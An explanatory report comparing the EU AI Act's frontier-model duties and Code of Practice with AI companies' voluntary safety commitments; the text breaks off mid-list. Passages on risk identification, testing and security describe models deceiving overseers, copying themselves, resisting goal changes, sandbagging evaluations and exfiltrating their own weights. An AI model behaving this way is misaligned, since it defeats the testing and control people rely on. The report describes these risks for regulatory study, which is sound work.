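# The EU AI Act's frontier-model rules and AI companies' voluntary safety commitments: how they compare and how far the EU rules reach

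## Background: the AI Act's frontier-model rules and the companies' own commitments

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its text deals with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers, and sets stricter rules for riskier uses. One chapter covers the large models that many products are built on. Its heaviest duties fall on the developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, and most of those developers have their headquarters outside Europe. Reuters, in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), gave Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as examples of affected companies, of which only Mistral, a French company, is European.

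Before these duties took effect in August 2025, most of the same companies had publicly and voluntarily promised to test their models for severe risks and to keep those risks within limits. As the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU opted for binding rules. The companies therefore now work under two sets of rules on much the same subjects, only one of which is backed by fines. It is harder to establish whether the EU's law has changed what companies and governments do outside Europe than how far the two sets of rules agree.

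### Which models the rules cover

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other developers can build into many different products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The company that develops such a model and puts it on the market under its own name is the "provider", even if it gives the model away.

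The definition doesn't include a number, so the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has added a working threshold measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. According to the Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language.

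All providers of such models have basic duties under Article 53 of the Act. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used to train the model. Providers that release a model openly, with its parameters free for anyone to download and modify, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

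The frontier rules are based on the concept of systemic risk, which the European Commission explains as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. The legal definition sets three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. The level that counts as high-impact rises as the most advanced models improve.

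A changing standard is hard for regulators to measure, so the AI Act uses training compute as a shortcut. The European Commission's *Article 51* (official text of July 2026) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

A rough calculation shows where that line falls. Training runs each token (a word or piece of a word) through the model and then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it learns. The first step takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the adjustment takes about four. A common rule of thumb is therefore that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. The calculation can use about 15 trillion tokens, the amount that leading models seemed to use, according to Nicholas Caputo's *Governing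 AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025).

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three and a half times the threshold. A model of about 111 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text would just reach it.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will cross it, so the notice can be due before training ends. With the notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, lists the criteria for designation, which include the number of parameters,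 the quality or size of the training data, and compute.

Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, calls for the threshold to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the number of companies developing models with systemic risk at "a handful". By mid-2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, and researchers including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Nine months later Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission can change the threshold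 without reopening the Act and describes it as under review, but the figure in the July 2026 text is still 10^25.

Caputo objects to more than the level of the threshold. The threshold rests on the idea that capability comes from scale in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. Developers have since obtained large gains from "reasoning" methods, in which a model spends more computation while answering, and little of this shows up in a count of training operations. On paper, the Act's other routes, capability tests and designation, meet the objection. Caputo doubts that they will matter much, because an office with few staff needs a clear cutoff to decide where to look, and the compute figure is the only one it has.

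### The four duties of Article 55, the dates and the fines

Once a model falls into the systemic-risk class, Article 55 adds four duties to the basic ones. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and document the results;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether these arise from the development of the model, its release or its use;
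- keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, along with possible corrective measures;
- keep the model and the physical infrastructure on which it runs adequately secure against cyberattack.

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Read literally, the definition requires the event to "lead to" one of these harms, so a near miss does not clearly qualify.

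Article 55 sets no numbers or test protocols for its four duties, so it does not specify how many evaluations are enough or what level of risk is too high. The Act leaves these details to codes of practice, which the AI Office helps industry and experts draw up, and in the longer run to European technical standards. A provider may rely on an approved code to show that it complies; otherwise, it must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The resulting Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that rejects it must still meet all the requirements of Article 55.

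The obligations arrived in stages, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) sets out:

- From 2 August 2025, the duties apply to providers of general-purpose models.
- From 2 August 2026, the Commission can enforce them, with fines if necessary.
- By 2 August 2027, providers must bring into line the models that they had already placed on the market before August 2025.

The duties bound companies during the first year, but the Commission could not yet punish a breach. Reuters described that year, less exactly, as time for companies to comply.

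The ceiling for fines is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with sales of 20 billion euros the maximum is 600 million. The fixed sum matters only for providers with a turnover below 500 million euros, a group that can include young developers with large models and small revenues. (Press reports often give higher figures, up to 35 million euros or 7% of turnover. Those belong to the Act's list of prohibited practices.)

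The Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent conduct. The grounds are breaching a duty, ignoring a formal request for information or answering it misleadingly, failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate. A company can therefore be fined during an inquiry for failing to cooperate, even if its model turns out to be safe. When setting the amount, the Commission must take account of commitments the provider has made under a code of practice, which gives companies a modest financial reason to sign. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

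### How the Act binds companies outside Europe

Article 2 applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". The duties apply once a provider first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges for the model.

A company cannot avoid the rules simply by keeping a model behind its own products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* applies them to models inside larger AI systems, and to models used internally if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, an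 exemption that became important in 2026.

Article 54 requires a provider from outside the Union to appoint an authorised representative established inside it before placing a model on the EU market, so that someone in Europe can answer for the company. The representative must check that the technical documentation exists and that the provider has met its obligations, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after release, and give the AI Office information in response to a reasoned request. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. Openly released models are also exempt from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk.

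These rules govern access to the European market. The Act does not require a company to give American or Indian users the same safeguards as European users, and it does not cover a model that its developer never offers in the EU. Any influence outside the EU would have to be indirect.

EU institutions hoped the AI Act would have influence beyond Europe. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then about to become Commission president, and the German chancellor Angela Merkel called for an AI counterpart to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that companies and legislators copied around the world. When the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, approved the AI Act in May 2024, it called the law "the first of its kind in the world" and said it "can set a global standard". The European Commission says on its *AI Act* page that the law "positions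 Europe to play a leading role globally". The wording of Recital 8 of the Act is more reserved. It refers to the EU "being a global leader in the development of secure, trustworthy and ethical AI", which is an ambition for European technology at least as much as for European rules.

The operative articles contain little of this. The closest is Article 56, under which the AI Office is to encourage codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". That allows for outside influence on the EU's codes, since the drafters in Brussels are to look at what others are doing.

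### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the name "Brussels effect" to the spread of EU rules beyond EU borders without any treaty or formal agreement. It takes two forms. In the de facto form, companies apply the EU standard to their business elsewhere because one standard is cheaper or simpler than several. In the de jure form, other governments adopt laws that resemble the EU's. The GDPR is the usual illustration of both: Apple and Google extended its standards to their worldwide business, and it inspired privacy laws in California in 2018 and Brazil in 2020, as the political scientist Ben Crum (2025) recounts in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*

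Bradford's theory has five conditions:

- The market must be large enough that foreign companies would rather comply than leave.
- The regulator must have the expertise and the powers to write workable rules and enforce them.
- The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, or companies would have nothing to carry abroad.
- The regulated business must be unable to escape by moving. European consumers stay in Europe, so a company that wants to sell to them cannot shift the sale to a more lenient country. Bradford calls such targets inelastic.
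- The product must be costly to split by region. If a company can cheaply make one version for Europe and another for everyone else, it has no reason to extend the European standard. She calls this non-divisibility.

Frontier models only partly meet the last condition. A developer trains one model at great expense and serves it to the whole world, so testing that model for safety and protecting the files that contain it benefit users everywhere. But paperwork for the AI Office, release dates, and many of the filters a company places around a model after training are easy to confine to Europe. The de facto effect is therefore likely to be strongest for duties that apply to the model itself and weakest for those that apply to its sale.

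In the best-known forecast for AI, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the EU's regime. For companies, they applied Bradford's conditions, focusing on the cost of making two versions. If compliance requires a change early in development, a company that also wants a non-compliant version must maintain two technical systems, and may find it cheaper to sell the compliant one everywhere. For governments, they described four channels: other countries might copy the EU's text because they thought it good, the EU might promote it in international bodies, adopting it might be less costly for countries whose companies already complied, and the EU might attach it to trade terms. They thought China more likely than the United States to follow.

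This forecast appeared in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, and dealt with the Commission's original proposal, which had no chapter on general-purpose models. The authors expected the de facto effect mainly for "high-risk" products, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers, a category they estimated at 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They wrote only that large models "may also" experience an effect, though they foresaw that legislators might add rules for them. Because their main prediction concerned high-risk products, the success or failure of the frontier rules abroad would not settle whether it was right.

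Crum is more doubtful. He argues that the GDPR built on decades of privacy law, whereas AI regulators are deeply uncertain about what the risks are and which rules work. He therefore expects governments to watch one another and copy selectively, with the EU as one participant among several, a pattern that political scientists call experimentalist governance. He adds that politics has turned against the EU's hopes. He points to American pressure against European digital rules after Donald Trump's return to office, and to the refusal of the United States and Britain to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Crum also wrote too early to measure the Act's effect, as he says himself, since his article came out in August 2025, the month the duties began to apply.

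It is also unclear whether the Act's spread would be welcome. Crum cites Almada and Radu, who argue that the Act tries to protect fundamental rights with tools designed for product safety, and that a successful Brussels effect would export this weakness to other countries.

### Voluntary commitments, July 2023 to May 2024

Anyone who credits the EU with a company's safety practices has to reckon with dates. The companies made their main promises while the Act was still under negotiation:

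- June 2023: the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the Act, which included duties for what it called foundation models.
- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary pledges at the White House. They promised internal and external security testing before release, protection of unreleased model weights (the files of learned parameters), and public reports on what their systems could and could not do.
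- September 2023: eight more companies joined the White House pledges. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early example of a company safety framework.
- October 2023: the G7 governments issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. President Joe Biden signed an executive order with a compute threshold of its own, 10^26 FLOP, ten times the figure the EU would choose. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as Caputo records.
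- November 2023: at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments and leading developers backed the testing of new models by public safety institutes before release.
- December 2023: the EU's negotiators reached political agreement on the Act on 9 December. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework later that month.
- May 2024: Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework. On 21 May, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The Council gave the AI Act its formal approval on the same day, a date that European Sources Online confirms.

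The White House pledges already covered testing, risk and security, three of the four subjects of Article 55. They included no duty to report serious incidents to a regulator, and they carried no fines. So even where the EU's law requires a company to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, the law may not be why the company runs the test. But the pledges were not necessarily independent of the Act. The Commission had proposed it in April 2021, and by the summer of 2023 any large developer could see that binding rules for its models were likely. Some of the pledges may have been attempts to shape or soften those rules.

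The companies' commitments could also influence the EU rules. When work on the Code of Practice began in autumn 2024, the company frameworks and the Seoul commitments were among the most detailed "international approaches" its drafters could consult.

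## The EU Code of Practice: what its safety and security chapter requires

The European Commission published the final Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of such models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to companies that fall under Article 55. The safety and security chapter expands that article's four duties into ten commitments, with definitions, deadlines and lists of what each document must contain.

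Nine independent experts wrote the chapter at the Commission's request. The chairs were Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, and the vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2022 forecast of the Brussels effect. In a statement published in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the full text, the experts said they assumed that 5 to 15 companies would come under the systemic-risk duties. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, put the number of models already above the compute threshold at about 33. One company can have several such models, so the two figures need not conflict. The experts also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and they joined the calls for the Commission to revise the threshold.

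### Legal status

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet the duties of Article 55 whether or not they sign. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* explains that a company that doesn't sign must show that its own methods work equally well. Soder and Prović expected such companies to face closer scrutiny. They also thought the Code showed how the Commission would probably interpret the Act, which makes it relevant even to companies that never sign.

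Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company complies with the law. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, describe the Code as a guide for demonstrating compliance but add that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Missing a deadline in the Code is also not among the Act's listed grounds for a fine, so the Commission would have to show that the company had breached the Act itself.

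Recital 117 of the Act, however, allows the Commission to declare a code binding throughout the EU, as the technology news site The Decoder pointed out during the drafting. The article's author thought such a declaration would give the Code's measures the force of law. Companies that disliked a measure therefore had reason to oppose it even if they did not intend to sign.

### Writing a framework

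A signatory starts with a Safety and Security Framework, its own account of how it will find, measure and limit the systemic risks of its models. The framework must include:

- the points in a model's life at which the company will run quick additional tests, for example after a certain amount of training;
- the levels of risk, or tiers, by which the company will judge a model, and the safeguards it would need at each tier;
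- estimates of when it expects to have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached;
- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in its decisions to go ahead, and how;
- who in the company is responsible for managing the risks.

The company must give the framework its final internal approval within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the compute threshold, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of that approval.

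Once a model is on the market, the company must review the framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or staff are not following it. The review must list every departure from the framework since the last review and explain why it happened. The company can rewrite the framework, including the tiers, as long as it records how and why in a changelog and the result is at least "state of the art". The Code's glossary defines that term as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. The standard is high but has no fixed content, and the company is the first to judge whether it has met it.

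### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess four risks for each model. The drafters selected them partly by considering "international approaches", as Article 56 of the Act directs:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** The model could make such weapons much easier to obtain or use, or make an attack much more damaging. Accidents count too.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, for example because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
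- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

The company must also look for other systemic risks. It starts from broad headings (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and considers examples such as major accidents, threats to privacy and the concentration of power. It then checks which of these meet the Act's definition of systemic risk for its model. It could conclude that none do, but it must fully assess the four listed risks before concluding the same about them.

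For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios describing how the harm could happen. A cyber scenario might start with a small criminal group and end with a power grid shut down. The scenarios later determine what the tests have to measure.

### Testing the model

To analyse a risk, the company gathers background information, tests the model, works out how it could cause harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The estimate can use words instead of numbers. The Future of Life Institute's edition of the chapter gives "moderate" and "critical" as acceptable scores.

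The rules on testing are more demanding. The Code requires testers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, because a careless test can make a dangerous model look safe. For example, a model given one attempt at a hacking task and no tools may fail, while a criminal group with the right software and a week to work could get it to succeed. Testers must also try to minimise the risk that the model deceives them, including by deliberately doing badly on a test, known as sandbagging.

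Evaluation teams need suitable access, which can include a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, because refusals may hide what the model can do. They also need enough computing power, staff and time. The Code gives 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. If a company relies on a safeguard to judge a risk acceptable, it must test whether attackers can get around that safeguard.

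### External evaluators and the two exceptions

In addition to its own testing, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model before release. The evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. They also need expertise in the risk in question, experience testing models and adequate information security.

The Code allows two exceptions. A company does not need external evaluators for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result. The company must also know the reference model well, which the Code presumes if the company made it. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor gains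 that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship usually could not. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* quotes Anderljung's summary that external evaluators are necessary when a model might "pose greater risk than models already on the EU market".

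The other exception applies when the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must treat the lack of outside tests as an additional uncertainty when it assesses the risk. In either case, the company must justify the exception in its report to the AI Office. But it decides for itself whether the exception applies, and the AI Office might not see the reasons until the model is on sale.

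After release, the company must also give an adequate number of outside researchers free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules on matters such as user data and disclosure. It can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

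### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The company then compares the results with the tiers in its framework. For each of the four listed risks, it must have defined measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. In a hypothetical example, a company might set its top cyber tier at a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. The Code does not set any tiers, so two signatories can set different limits for the same risk and both follow the Code.

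The comparison must leave a safety margin in case tests underestimated the model, its abilities improve after the assessment, or users find ways around the safeguards. The company must explain why its tiers and margins make each risk, and all the risks together, acceptable.

A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it does not, or if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must act before going ahead:

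1. It holds back the model, restricts access to it, withdraws it or recalls it, as necessary.
2. It adds safety or security measures.
3. It repeats the assessment, from identifying the risks to judging them.

The rule covers development as well as release, so a bad result can require a company to stop training.

The company makes this decision itself. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release, and it does not give external evaluators a veto. The company must state in its framework whether outsiders influence the decision, but it can state that they do not. The Commission can intervene only through its enforcement powers under the Act, which include ordering a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

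### Safeguards and responsibilities

The Code lets each company choose its safety measures. The Code's examples include cleaning the training data, filtering what users send and receive, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and releasing it to vetted users first. The chosen measures must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

The Code is more specific on security. The company must protect the model's weights at least against insiders and capable criminals. Insiders include the model itself, in case it tries to copy its weights out of the company's systems. The glossary describes the criminals as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to 1 million euros on one operation. This minimum excludes government hackers, though the company must consider other attackers it expects, given how capable its models are. An appendix lists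 measures such as a register of every copy of the weights, strong encryption and background checks on staff. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim.

A model needs none of this protection if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing it. As open models improve, this exemption means that signatories have to secure fewer closed models.

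The Code requires signatories to divide responsibility for risk within the company, much as banks do. A signatory satisfies the rule if a board committee or similar body oversees risk, the heads of research or products are responsible for the risks they create, and a senior executive who runs neither research nor products monitors those risks. An internal audit function or equivalent checks the system.

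### The Model Report

The company must send the results to the AI Office in a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the model, explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and states what would change that view. It gives the test results and how the company obtained them, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check the company's interpretation of the scores. It also includes any available reports from external evaluators and outlines the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. The company can redact only what national security law requires.

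A company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. It must then send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for releasing the model and describing any developments that change the broader risks. So the public can start using a model before European officials have the detailed test results.

The company must update the report when something seriously undermines its reasons for calling the risks acceptable. For its most capable models, the company must also update the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a better one will replace it within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe. If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for a new report, it must finish the assessment and the report before releasing the change.

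The public gets less information, because a signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or limit systemic risk, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information.

### Reporting serious incidents

The Code turns the Act's phrase "without undue delay" into deadlines that depend on the type of harm:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
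|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or their escape through the model's own actions | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. The company must report even without proof if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was a cause. The deadlines allow for exceptional circumstances.

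The first report covers the basic facts, including the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with an analysis of the root cause within 60 days of the resolution. One of the Code's recitals states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The five-day category covers cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions take priority where the two texts conflict, so a company could argue that a break-in that caused none of the harms listed in the Act is not reportable. Such an event might instead count as a "near miss", which the Code defines as a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. A near miss can oblige a company to update its Model Report, but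 the Code sets no separate deadline for reporting it.

### One model from the threshold to six months after release

The deadlines are easier to follow with an example. Norvale, an invented company that has signed the Code, is training its first model large enough to pose systemic risk. The model unexpectedly crosses the compute threshold on 1 February 2027, and Norvale plans to release it on 1 June.

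| Date in 2027 | What Norvale does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Crosses 10^25 FLOP in training | The Act presumes high-impact capabilities |
| 15 February | Notifies the Commission | The Act: within two weeks |
| 15 March | Approves its framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| 22 March | Gives the AI Office the framework | Five business days after approval |
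| April and May | Completes its risk assessment, with external evaluators | Before release |
| 1 June | Releases the model and delivers the Model Report | By the time of release |
| 22 June | Delivers the full report, if it sent only an interim one on 1 June | Up to 15 business days late |
| 6 September | Learns that criminals used the model to break into a shipping company's network | The reporting period starts |
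| 11 September | Sends the first incident report | Five days |
| 20 September | Resolves the incident | |
| 19 November | Sends the final incident report | 60 days after resolution |
| 1 December | Delivers an updated Model Report | Six months after the last one |

Norvale has less time for the external tests than the table suggests. A public call for evaluators and the tests could each take 20 business days, so Norvale would have to open the call by early April to release the model on 1 June. If no suitable evaluator replied, it could still release the model that day, but it would first have to allow for the extra uncertainty of having no external tests.

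The 11 September deadline falls on a Saturday because the Code counts incident deadlines in calendar days, though it counts most other deadlines in business days. If the attack had stopped a port from working in a serious and irreversible way, Norvale would have had until 8 September. Norvale must also consider whether the attack undermines its original reasons for finding the cyber risk acceptable. If so, it must do a new full assessment and update the Model Report within "a reasonable amount of time", without waiting for December. Its first annual review of the framework is due by 1 June 2028.

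### What the drafters took from company frameworks

The Code went through four versions in eight months. The first three came out on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). More than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments commented during the drafting, Soder and Prović report. The drafters shortened the text as they went. The third draft had 16 safety and security commitments, according to LexisNexis' *Commission experts publish third draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and the final chapter has ten.

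The chapter's central mechanism came from the companies. Under the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a company names in advance the capabilities that would make a model too dangerous without further safeguards, and promises to add those safeguards when a model reaches that point, or to stop. Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, compared these policies with the Code's second draft. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, found "the core elements" of this approach in the draft's requirement for a framework. The final text keeps the mechanism in its tiers and its rule on unacceptable risk.

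The drafters also took up some of researchers' criticisms of the company policies. Researchers had complained that the policies did not explain how a model might lead to a catastrophe, and both the second draft and the final Code require companies to work this out. They had also complained that outsiders could not compare one company's thresholds with another's. The second draft required signatories to define their tiers, where possible, "on a fixed and comparable scale", but the final text has no such clause. The Model Reports may let the AI Office compare companies, but each company still measures risk on its own scale.

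Whistleblower protection also shrank. Soder and Prović note that earlier drafts had specific provisions, while the final text refers to the existing EU directive, which probably does not cover employees in the United States, where many of these companies' staff work. The Code still lists not retaliating against staff who report risks to the authorities, but only as one possible sign of a healthy company culture. The drafters considered the existing legal protections limited, and their statement called on the AI Office to open a reporting channel for whistleblowers.

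This history makes it harder to claim that the EU is exporting its rules. Soder and Prović conclude that the drafters designed the Code more to give legal weight to norms already emerging internationally than to spread new rules through the Brussels effect. Duties with no clear precedent in company policies, such as fixed deadlines for reporting incidents and unredacted reports to a regulator, are therefore a better test of EU influence.

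The Code has since begun to influence company safety frameworks in turn. In August 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published a template for companies, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on the common elements of existing company policies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter might shape what people around the world expect of frontier developers.

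### The dispute over external evaluation

Companies objected most persistently to mandatory outside testing of their models. Two unsigned industry papers in the German parliament's lobby register show how the argument developed. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which addressed the second draft, accused the drafters of "scope creep" and of reviving ideas that legislators had rejected. It argued that mandatory third-party assessments could expose trade secrets and create bottlenecks.

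*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* made a more detailed legal case against compulsory external testing. The Act requires companies to evaluate their models but does not prescribe a method, and according to the paper, Recital 114 lets them choose between internal and external testing. The paper also argued that few experts can assess these risks, the science of testing is young, and there are no settled standards for judging whether an evaluator's results are valid. Compulsory external testing might therefore use up scarce staff and money without making anyone safer. The paper recommended encouraging external testing only where a model posed additional risks, the company lacked the expertise itself and a qualified assessor was available.

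Supporters saw the shortage of evaluators as a reason to require external evaluation. The think tank interface argued in its *Position Statement* that guaranteed demand would bring new testing organisations into the market and lower the cost, which would help smaller developers most. It wanted external assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found nobody suitable. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomed the requirement because outside evaluators bring a wider range of expertise and make the results easier to trust. The policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that he thought large companies could mostly manage even the draft's most intensive demands, though he had other reservations about it.

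The best-known argument for the Code's external evaluation requirement is that companies should not grade their own homework, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* puts it. A developer that has spent heavily on a model has an interest in finding it safe enough to sell.

Bengio defended the drafts in more general terms. In February 2025, he expected heavy pressure as the Code neared completion and rejected some of the criticism, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Bengio, leading drafter of EU code of practice for AI models*. He said the Code should create a level playing field and encourage innovation in safety. A level playing field matters particularly for external testing, since a careful company that pays for it loses time to rivals that do not. When the US government later sent the Commission a letter criticising the Code, Bengio treated the letter as helpful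 suggestions and called the drafting process "exemplary", according to Hersey (2025), in *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful*.

The final version of the Code is close to interface's proposal on the search for an evaluator, since its example of a 20-business-day call amounts to the same four weeks. Unlike interface's proposal, it exempts similarly safe models. It only partly addresses the complaint that companies assess their own models, because the company chooses the evaluator and decides what to do about the results.

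Industry's other requests on the third draft had mixed success:

| Request in *Key Considerations* | Final Code |
|---|---|
| Make external assessment optional | Compulsory, with two exceptions |
| Remove harmful manipulation from the risks that companies must assess | Still there |
| Drop a risk assessment for each model due four weeks after notification | Gone; only the general framework is due by then |
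| Drop reporting of near misses | No separate reports, but serious-incident reports must include relevant patterns of near misses |
| Drop detailed qualifications for testing teams | Still there, but only as indications |
| Limit tests in other languages to those the company supports | No requirement to test in several languages |

Lobbying may have caused the changes in the table, but the drafters were also trying to simplify the text. In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the process and had weakened the rules, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The groups were writing before the final version, which kept the measure the companies had opposed most strongly.

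Whether that measure goes beyond the Act depends largely on how one reads Recital 114, which refers to internal or external testing "as appropriate". Industry reads this as leaving the choice to the company, but it can equally mean that the choice depends on the risk, so that a model more dangerous than any before it needs outside testing. Article 55 gives the stricter reading some support, because it requires state-of-the-art evaluation methods and a company's own tests may fall short of them. A company that prefers the looser reading can decline to sign the Code and instead defend its internal tests under the Act. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, complaining that some of the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025).

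## The Seoul commitments and the company safety frameworks that followed

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 each promised to have a published safety framework by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one.

### What the companies promised

The text has eight numbered commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces in full. Each company undertook to:

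- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
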